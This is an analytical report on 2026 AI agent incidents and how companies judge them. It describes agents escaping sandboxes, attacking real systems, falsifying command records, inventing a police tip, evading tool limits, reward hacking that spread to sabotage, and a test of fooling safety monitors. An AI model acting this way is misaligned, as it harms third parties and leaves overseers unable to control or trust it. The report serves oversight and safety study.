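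OpenAI's staff seem to have wrongly believed that these particular agents could not get out of this particular environment, which the company had tested. They can hardly have thought that agents would never try to escape, since Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among AI developers that an incident like this had been expected for a long time. Turner's model covers such narrow beliefs, but this mistake reveals little about how the company regards larger hazards.

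Some evidence also suggests that Turner's model is not the whole explanation. The leaders' ignorance of the message board fits his model, but the on-call advice in June and the executives' answer to the two employees look more like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. However, one acceptance does not establish a process of normalization, and no series of decisions like NASA's has come to light at OpenAI. The company's internal records could show which account fits better.

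- The late-May team's messages would show whether it reported what it saw, and to whom.
- The incident record for 27 June should contain the reasons for letting the evaluation run. A reference to earlier cases that had turned out harmless would suggest normalized deviance. If the record treats the traffic as an expected part of a hacking test, the responders misread it.
- Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had some account of the compromise to go on. It matters whether that account mentioned other agents or only a flaw in Artifactory.
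- The two employees' emails, with their dates and the replies, would show how specific the warning about monitoring was.
- OpenAI has sent the European Commission an incident report on the German wiki, as Nolan notes. The Commission has not revealed when it arrived, and the date would help to establish when the company began to take the episode seriously.
- A count of similar alerts that proved harmless would test the hindsight defence directly.

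Some of these records may become public. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. In a letter dated 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches. It also requested a list of every time the company's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorized. Only such a list would show whether the "related incidents" an employee mentioned to Booth numbered two or three or a few dozen.

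## Whether recurring misbehaviour is wrongly judged minor

No public list covers every escape by OpenAI's agents, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 similar cases, across several companies' models, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Companies often treat such cases as faults to fix one at a time. If that is right, careful testing should produce a long list of incidents. But if the incidents share a cause that can also produce much worse behaviour, companies that fix them separately may be doing what Turner described as minimizing an emerging danger.

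### METR's 44 incidents

METR began the catalogue for an assessment it carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of models the companies shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

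METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within its task, and in the highest it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A Claude model then places each incident within its tier, based on how hard a human would find it to do the same thing (for overreach) or how hard the behaviour would be to discover reliably (for deception). The scores measure how difficult an agent would be to control, so an incident can score highly without having hurt anyone.

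Twenty-five of the 44 incidents combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if somebody had applied it.

Companies don't always use monitoring, and OpenAI ran tests without it in July. METR's conclusion is also slightly circular, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would probably not appear in a catalogue of incidents that people found. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

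METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a test in which one of METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model, to see how easily one might escape notice. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models reason in writing when a task is hard, so METR thinks they would find this kind of evasion very difficult.

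METR's wider findings give some support to both views of the incidents. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. That sounds like a common but ordinary fault. Yet METR also concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an agent can do something dangerous without seeking power.

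### Whether cheating on tests leads to worse behaviour

Nobody can tell from the break-in how much OpenAI's rewards for cheating contributed to it, but Anthropic has run experiments on the general question. The first was published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Claude's development where those cheats would work.

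The model learned to cheat on tests, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

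Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated at almost every opportunity.

One explanation is that a model learns to act like a rule-breaking system when it cheats against its instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. If so, two models could cheat equally often while only one was heading towards worse misbehaviour, and counting the cheats would not reveal which.

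The researchers had supplied the cheats and chosen tasks that rewarded them, so they showed that the effect is possible, not that it arises in ordinary training. A follow-up in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came closer to normal conditions. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real training environments, which are tasks together with the software that scores them. Earlier models had exploited some of these, and reviewers had found that the others were open to cheating. The researchers then put the trained model in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other organizations' simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. The original model and several of Anthropic's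 public models misbehaved less.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding small cheats can produce behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers chose every environment for its flaws. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged just over a tenth of them, and some of those were merely broken. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating it takes to produce the effect. Another AI model simulated all the systems under attack, and the trained model might have behaved differently towards real ones.

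Anthropic later got a partly contrary result when it investigated the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next action. It found examples in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, and biased reasoning had become less common from one generation of public models to the next. Rewarded cheating therefore doesn't seem to explain every kind of misbehaviour, and Anthropic doesn't argue that it does.

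Anthropic had already acted on one small sign of trouble in February 2026, when it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also earning rewards for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. On other occasions, its staff dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false positives. In Turner's terms, they noticed the warnings but misread them, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

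### The milder verdict that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organizations during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated.

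In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and fifteen real systems ran it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), notes that the model had reasoned beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be "not okay, and surely not the intended solution". The model then decided the environment was staged, and carried on.

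In September Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident after altering the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company accepted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. The model had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so this fault is closer to an ordinary one that clearer instructions can reduce.

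Anthropic had described milder versions of both problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier system cards. Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic maintains that the later incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, but says they changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. At this one company, staff had found and published the faults before the worse incidents occurred, but did not learn from pre-release tests that those incidents were coming.

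In the company's favour, it corrected itself in public within six weeks, and its models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not try to conceal their actions, and in some cases tried to stop. IST likewise found that the agents in the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed focused on their tasks. In every case, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and they had a way onto the internet. A company can correct all three conditions. However, IST asks whether similar behaviour at two leading companies means that their models have crossed the same threshold of ability. If so, better containment would reduce the damage without removing the cause.

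### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of less dramatic incident. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server. It submitted sensitive forms on real websites. It got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

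According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, the cases described in detail arose during work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, not during hacking tests. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description.

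Poor instructions explain part of this. They prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, although it accepts that people give its models ambiguous tasks every day. An instruction to make up example tasks may have encouraged Claude to invent a witness. But a person given the same instructions would probably have realised that they should not practise on a murder inquiry.

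Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after Claude had sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police said detecting and reporting the tip took two months, and called the delay "unacceptable".

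Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal based on what happened in the cases it had found so far. That is fair for the false tip, which wasted very little of anyone's time. But the harm was small because of a spam filter that Anthropic did not control, and the filtering is no evidence of how Claude would behave on a site without a filter. The tip was a near miss, so it is more informative about the hazard than the small amount of damage suggests. The long delay also weakens the judgment, because an organization that doesn't know a false submission came from an AI model can't report any harm that followed.

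The company also considered these cases significantly less severe than those it had reported in July and September. That is probably right, but the earlier cases included an attack on a real company's database, which makes it easy for other incidents to look minor. Before the summer, a model running commands on an outsider's server might have been the main news. When each incident is ranked against the worst one so far, the range of behaviour that looks minor can grow even if every ranking is correct. Anthropic doesn't seem to have come to accept the behaviour, since it briefed the White House, notified the agencies concerned and began changing Claude's training.

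### How the findings became a rating of low risk

One month later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less inclined to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox to see whether models would take advantage. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

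Anthropic bases its risk rating on a chain of claims rather than calculating it from such figures. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out these claims, and later system cards refer back to it. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. It says testers are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that any remaining misalignment might cause. A result like 3.1% presumably supports the claim about known misalignment by suggesting that the new model is no worse than those the report already covers.

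The rating measures the risk that a model's misbehaviour will lead to catastrophe. A low rating does not mean that the misbehaviour is rare or unimportant. A model could send false tips every week and still deserve a low rating if its misbehaviour was unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

The claim about misalignment that nobody has found is the hardest to support. Anthropic gives four arguments for it. The first, experience with its earlier models, resembles the reasoning of NASA's engineers about the O-rings. But Anthropic has other grounds, including its tests of each model and experiments in which researchers deliberately trained misaligned models. It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as abilities that change suddenly as models grow.

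What a risk report excludes can matter as much as the evidence it includes. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not fully negligible". The full report (Anthropic, 2025), published as practice for later assessments, excluded flattery and "test-hardcoding", a way of cheating on programming tests, as separate from sabotage. Within weeks, the company published the experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests went on to commit sabotage. The exclusion was reasonable given how people usually divided up the subject, but it separated cheating on tests from sabotage, and the later discovery that they were connected would have interested Turner.

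The rating has since got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, and six days later Anthropic disclosed what Mythos 5 had done. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. Anthropic had evidently taken some account of the bad news, but it released models under both ratings, and outsiders can't tell which findings would have led to a rating that prevented a release.

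Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He describes Anthropic's assessments as "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by judgment whether the new model has crossed a threshold. He still tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, and thinks the assessments usually lead to good decisions.

### Whether a falling rate means a shrinking hazard

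A drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, and other results also show improvement. When Anthropic recreated elements of the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time in one exercise, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement also has a plausible cause. Anthropic had repaired or removed flawed training environments and added others that teach good behaviour. It found that adding more environments that teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. If engineers know why a fault has become rarer, they have more reason to expect the improvement to last.

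Using Mythos 5 as the starting point makes the improvement look larger, though. Anthropic calls that model an outlier on several related tests. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 3.3%, according to Help Net Security. Mythos 5.2 therefore did better than its most recent predecessor by two scenarios in a thousand, which suggests stability more than progress.

Anthropic's models haven't improved steadily either. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that destructive actions in one set of tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations. Mythos 5 followed two months later and behaved worse than any other model Anthropic tested in its recreations of the incidents. The tests measured different things, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the low figure in April was a poor guide to how Mythos 5 would behave.

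The hazard could grow even if the rate of misbehaviour fell steadily. The expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, how many opportunities it gets, and how much damage it does each time. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is roughly thirteenfold, so if companies give agents thirteen times as many opportunities, the number of incidents will stay about the same. If the agents are also better at hacking, the total harm may rise. The same summary describes Mythos Preview as both Anthropic's best-aligned model and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model's rare lapses had more serious consequences.

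Another objection is that Anthropic now tests specifically for the behaviour behind the summer's incidents, and a good score on a familiar problem is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Mythos 5.2 may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company has barely measured this.

The fall is still good evidence that Anthropic has reduced a particular fault, at least compared with Mythos 5, but it is much weaker evidence about the hazard as a whole. To provide better evidence about that hazard, the company would need to publish how often its agents work in places where a lapse could do serious damage, and how that frequency is changing.

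### The missing denominator

METR's catalogue can't be used to calculate a rate either. It contains 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI, but Anthropic may just publish more. A company that looked less carefully for misbehaviour, or didn't publish what it found, would appear safer. METR also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

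To interpret a count, readers need to know how many runs produced it and in how many of those runs the model had a chance to misbehave. The following figures all concern Claude models overstepping in some way, but their denominators are quite different.

| What somebody measured | Result | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real systems, in Anthropic's July search | 6 runs, or about 1 in 23,500 | 141,006 hacking-test runs, most of them probably without a working internet connection |
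| Unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | 9 runs, or about 1 in 5 | 43 runs, all with internet access |
| Use of outside files or credentials by Mythos 5 | 39% | Scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox |
| The same for Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox |
| Unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in monitored use | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Single responses by the model |

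The second row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its rate is almost 5,000 times the first row's. The difference comes partly from the mixture of models and the difficulty of the task, but mostly, it seems, from whether the models had the opportunity to attack. A model without internet access can't attack anyone, so counting runs without access makes it look well behaved. The relevant denominator for the July incidents is the number of runs that had internet access, which IST's account does not give.

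The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the reported rate is per completion rather than per job. Anthropic reported that the actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response by the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a single job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response carried the same independent risk, a job with 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of including at least one such action.

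The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly people searched. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant records, but the search missed a group of them. The company noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records, using simple checks for signs of internet access to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This much larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

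That is the most thorough search any company has described, and it gives some support to the view that grave incidents were rare. How much support depends on the proportion of bad cases the search would catch. Anthropic partly measured this by testing its monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A search that repeats a model's mistaken reasoning may therefore miss the most worrying cases.

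### Telling a harmless anomaly from a precursor

Most of the unexpected things that models do will not lead to disaster, and a company that halted training for each one would soon stop looking for them. Engineers need a way to pick out the few that matter, and work from 2026 suggests some data that would help.

The most useful test so far is to change the circumstances and run the model again. Opus 4.7 mostly backed off when it had clues that an attack was unauthorized, while Mythos 5 continued despite several hints that its targets were real. Before this comparison, the two incidents looked like similar mistakes about a badly configured test. A company could test the false police tip in the same way, by giving Haiku 4.5 clearer instructions or a form on which a lie would have more obvious consequences. If the model stopped lying as the stakes rose, the original behaviour would look more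 like a harmless anomaly.

Experiments can also show whether a fault spreads to unrelated tasks. Researchers can train one copy of a model in environments that allow a particular cheat and another copy in environments that don't, then compare the two on those tasks. Anthropic has tested many cheats together this way, but has not published a test of one type at a time. Testing each type separately might show that most are harmless and a few cause nearly all the damage. Reviewers would then know which warnings they can dismiss.

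The hardest data to collect would come from following anomalies over time. Milder versions of the PyPI attack are easy to find in old system cards in hindsight. Knowing whether they were precursors would require listing every anomaly the companies recorded in, say, 2025, and counting how many reappeared in a more serious form. If one in three did, companies would be wrong to treat the rest as minor, whereas a rate of one in 500 would mean that the engineers who dismissed them were mostly right. The list would need to include the dull cases that never appear in a system card, and the number of runs behind each case.

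Such a study would also have to make its predictions in advance. Anthropic can now show that Mythos 5 scores unusually badly on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning, but it built some of those tests after the incidents. A fairer trial would rank new models on minor misbehaviour at release and check a year later whether the worst-ranked ones had caused the most serious trouble.

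## Whether knowledge of the hazards is ever put together

Researchers would need records from several companies to follow minor anomalies over a year, and no organization holds all of those records. Turner found that knowledge was similarly scattered before the disasters he studied.

The takeover of the German wiki in 2026 shows how widely such facts can be scattered. The wiki's moderators could see strangers filling their site. Nolan reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anybody can choose such a name. OpenAI could have checked its own records, but the Nightingale researchers had only the traces left on the site.

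Other volunteers then looked for similar cases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group called Swarmchasers says it has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers can read what the agents wrote but usually can't tell who was running them. Fortune (2026) describes the agents on several newly found sites as "seemingly built by OpenAI", and the outside evidence doesn't support a much firmer claim.

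### Who holds what

| Holder | What it can see | What it cannot see or may not publish |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Training records, internal models, alerts from monitoring | Other companies' records; they keep back trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws |
| Outside evaluators | The models and documents that companies show them | Whatever the companies leave out; they need permission to publish confidential material |
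| Government institutes | Several companies' models, tested under the same conditions | Most of what happens in training and inside the companies |
| Academics and independent researchers | Public models, published reports, conversations that users post | Internal models, and how often a behaviour occurs |
| Affected third parties | Their own logs and the damage | Whose agents were responsible and what they were trying to do |
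| Departing staff | What they worked on and what colleagues told them | Anything after they left; confidentiality agreements may cover the rest |

The companies know far more about the hazards than anyone else. OpenAI, for example, uses AI to monitor its internal coding agents, which, according to AI News, can reach internal systems and inspect the company's safeguards. Outsiders learn about those agents mainly from what OpenAI chooses to publish.

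Sometimes only a company can connect a public fact with a private one. The ExploitGym paper had warned about impossible tasks, but its creators could not have known how OpenAI's agents had been reacting to such tasks since May. OpenAI had access to both facts before it ran the test in July.

Government institutes are better placed to compare rival companies' models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so by accident. AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* describes a routine evaluation, run with open internet access and some safety filters off, in which agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and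 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI could therefore see that two companies' models had a similar fault, but it would have needed the companies' training records to find the cause.

Independent researchers have to rely on what becomes public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 AI transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 incidents of what it calls scheming, and the number rose almost fivefold over the period, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. The rise is hard to interpret because people tend to post the conversations that surprise them, and more of them may have been using agents by March. A company with complete logs could work out whether its agents were misbehaving more often.

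Former employees can describe arguments that never appear in a log, but they often do so much later. Gretchen Krueger warned about Replika's vulnerable users in 2020, and her account of those warnings appeared in a newspaper in 2025.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's assessment of February and March 2026 is the most serious attempt so far to examine several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public one, which METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says runs to more than 300 pages.

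The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement, because some of its earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

The companies kept other kinds of control, though. A company could leave the pilot before it approved the use of its private information, and METR wouldn't disclose that it had left, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew. Companies could also redact private information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

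METR also says it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful reviewer might drop such a claim anyway, so the admission is less damaging than it sounds.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and this choice may have had a bigger downside. Probably few people outside the companies have seen the internal models and monitoring arrangements of four of them, and comparing them is the obvious way to discover that one company is doing something unusually risky. It is not publicly known whether METR noticed any sign in March of the monitoring gap that mattered at OpenAI in July, or whether its confidential report to OpenAI mentioned one.

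METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose, both to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood Research on 29 July to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work that evening and spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

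The agreement gave the investigators seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

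METR had previously proposed that investigations of this kind also ask whether the misbehaviour belonged to a broader pattern, which is close to the question Turner would have asked. The agreement left this question out. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless report in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The researchers may have learned this only after the attack, so the footnote doesn't prove that they knew in early July, when the leaders dealing with the damaged server did not. But they had information about a pattern that nobody had asked the investigators to pursue.

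The investigators' own timeline confirms that important data arrived late. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and a partial reconstruction of the message board, and received the full set of 1.2 million board entries late on the last day. They wrote a report saying they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August, when they were working with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the agents' relevant activity. The investigators had asked for more but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantially more time to collect everything. The investigators received a nearly complete set only on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August.

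OpenAI doesn't seem to have obstructed the investigators. It was still carrying out its own inquiry, let them return twice, and raised the limits on the computing they could use. But the late data mattered. On the last visit, the investigators learned that some agents had succeeded in falsifying the record of the commands they ran. A report published after the first or second visit would have omitted this.

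Some gaps remained. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, the day agents took control of the Artifactory server, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after the agreed period ended on 13 July. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out.

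Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. His comparison to a plane crash inquiry in which somebody had already destroyed the wreckage goes too far, since OpenAI had encrypted the model rather than destroyed it and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. His objection to the terms is stronger. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, pointed out that the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The investigators accept part of this criticism. They write that their concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about editing and redactions.

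OpenAI could remove any private information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the confidential version. The investigators state that no unexplained redaction concealed anything important to their conclusions. Readers therefore seem to have lost fairly little to the redactions and much more to the scope of the investigation. The investigators could honestly describe everything they saw without explaining why staff let the evaluation continue in June.

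### What has passed through the sharing channels

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main private channel between companies. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models (such as "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out these categories. The six members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so no Chinese developer is included.

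The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members have exchanged. The Forum has also used the information-sharing agreement to write guidance and build tests for prompts that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It says sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no example, so outsiders can't judge whether a shared warning has ever delayed a release or stopped a test.

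Agents' message boards don't fit these categories well, because a message board isn't a jailbreak and nobody was trying to steal a model. The Forum does give "model autonomy" as an example of a worrying capability, so OpenAI could have shared the discovery. But the team that saw the board in May would first have had to tell whoever at OpenAI dealt with the Forum.

The Forum published a warning about this kind of failure on 12 May, about two weeks before the team saw the board. It said that information may not reach the people who need it when "no one has been clearly designated to receive or act on" it.

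Governments are mostly outside this channel too. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in June that he had joined it because information about AI's risks would need to flow from the industry to the public and policymakers. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

Companies can also learn about one another's models by testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they were close to an agreement to do so again. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI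 and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also plan their own standards body. These talks show that the companies want to cooperate, but not what information they have exchanged.

METR works with AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by an American standards agency. But it also has a policy on protecting companies' confidential information, so what it learns from one company doesn't necessarily reach a government or another company. More evaluators may soon be in the same position. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

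The public can consult incident databases. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that uses AI to summarize news stories, and it has at least three entries on the German wiki takeover. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the takeover in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face and gives a different number of messages. The takeover happened once, in 2026, but anyone using these entries to look for a trend would find similar incidents in three different years. METR's catalogue is much more careful but far from complete.

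### How much is already public

AI companies publish far more about their hazards than the organizations Turner studied. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the public had OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers, Hugging Face's own timeline and the outside investigators' findings. Turner usually had to wait for an official inquiry to get that much information.

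Some of this candour was voluntary and did not follow a scandal. In July 2026 OpenAI described severe problems with an internal model that it had taken offline while it built new safeguards. Mowshowitz praised the disclosure as remarkably candid. He also reports that OpenAI did not post it on its official account because it worried that people would take it for self-promoting hype. Unlike a Coal Board warning about its tips, an AI company's warning about a powerful model can easily seem like boasting.

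Outsiders do sometimes combine companies' disclosures. In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* connected OpenAI's disclosures with one from Meta, which had accidentally given a model internet access during a test. The model had exploited a security flaw at another company. Readers could see a pattern that no single company's disclosure would have revealed.

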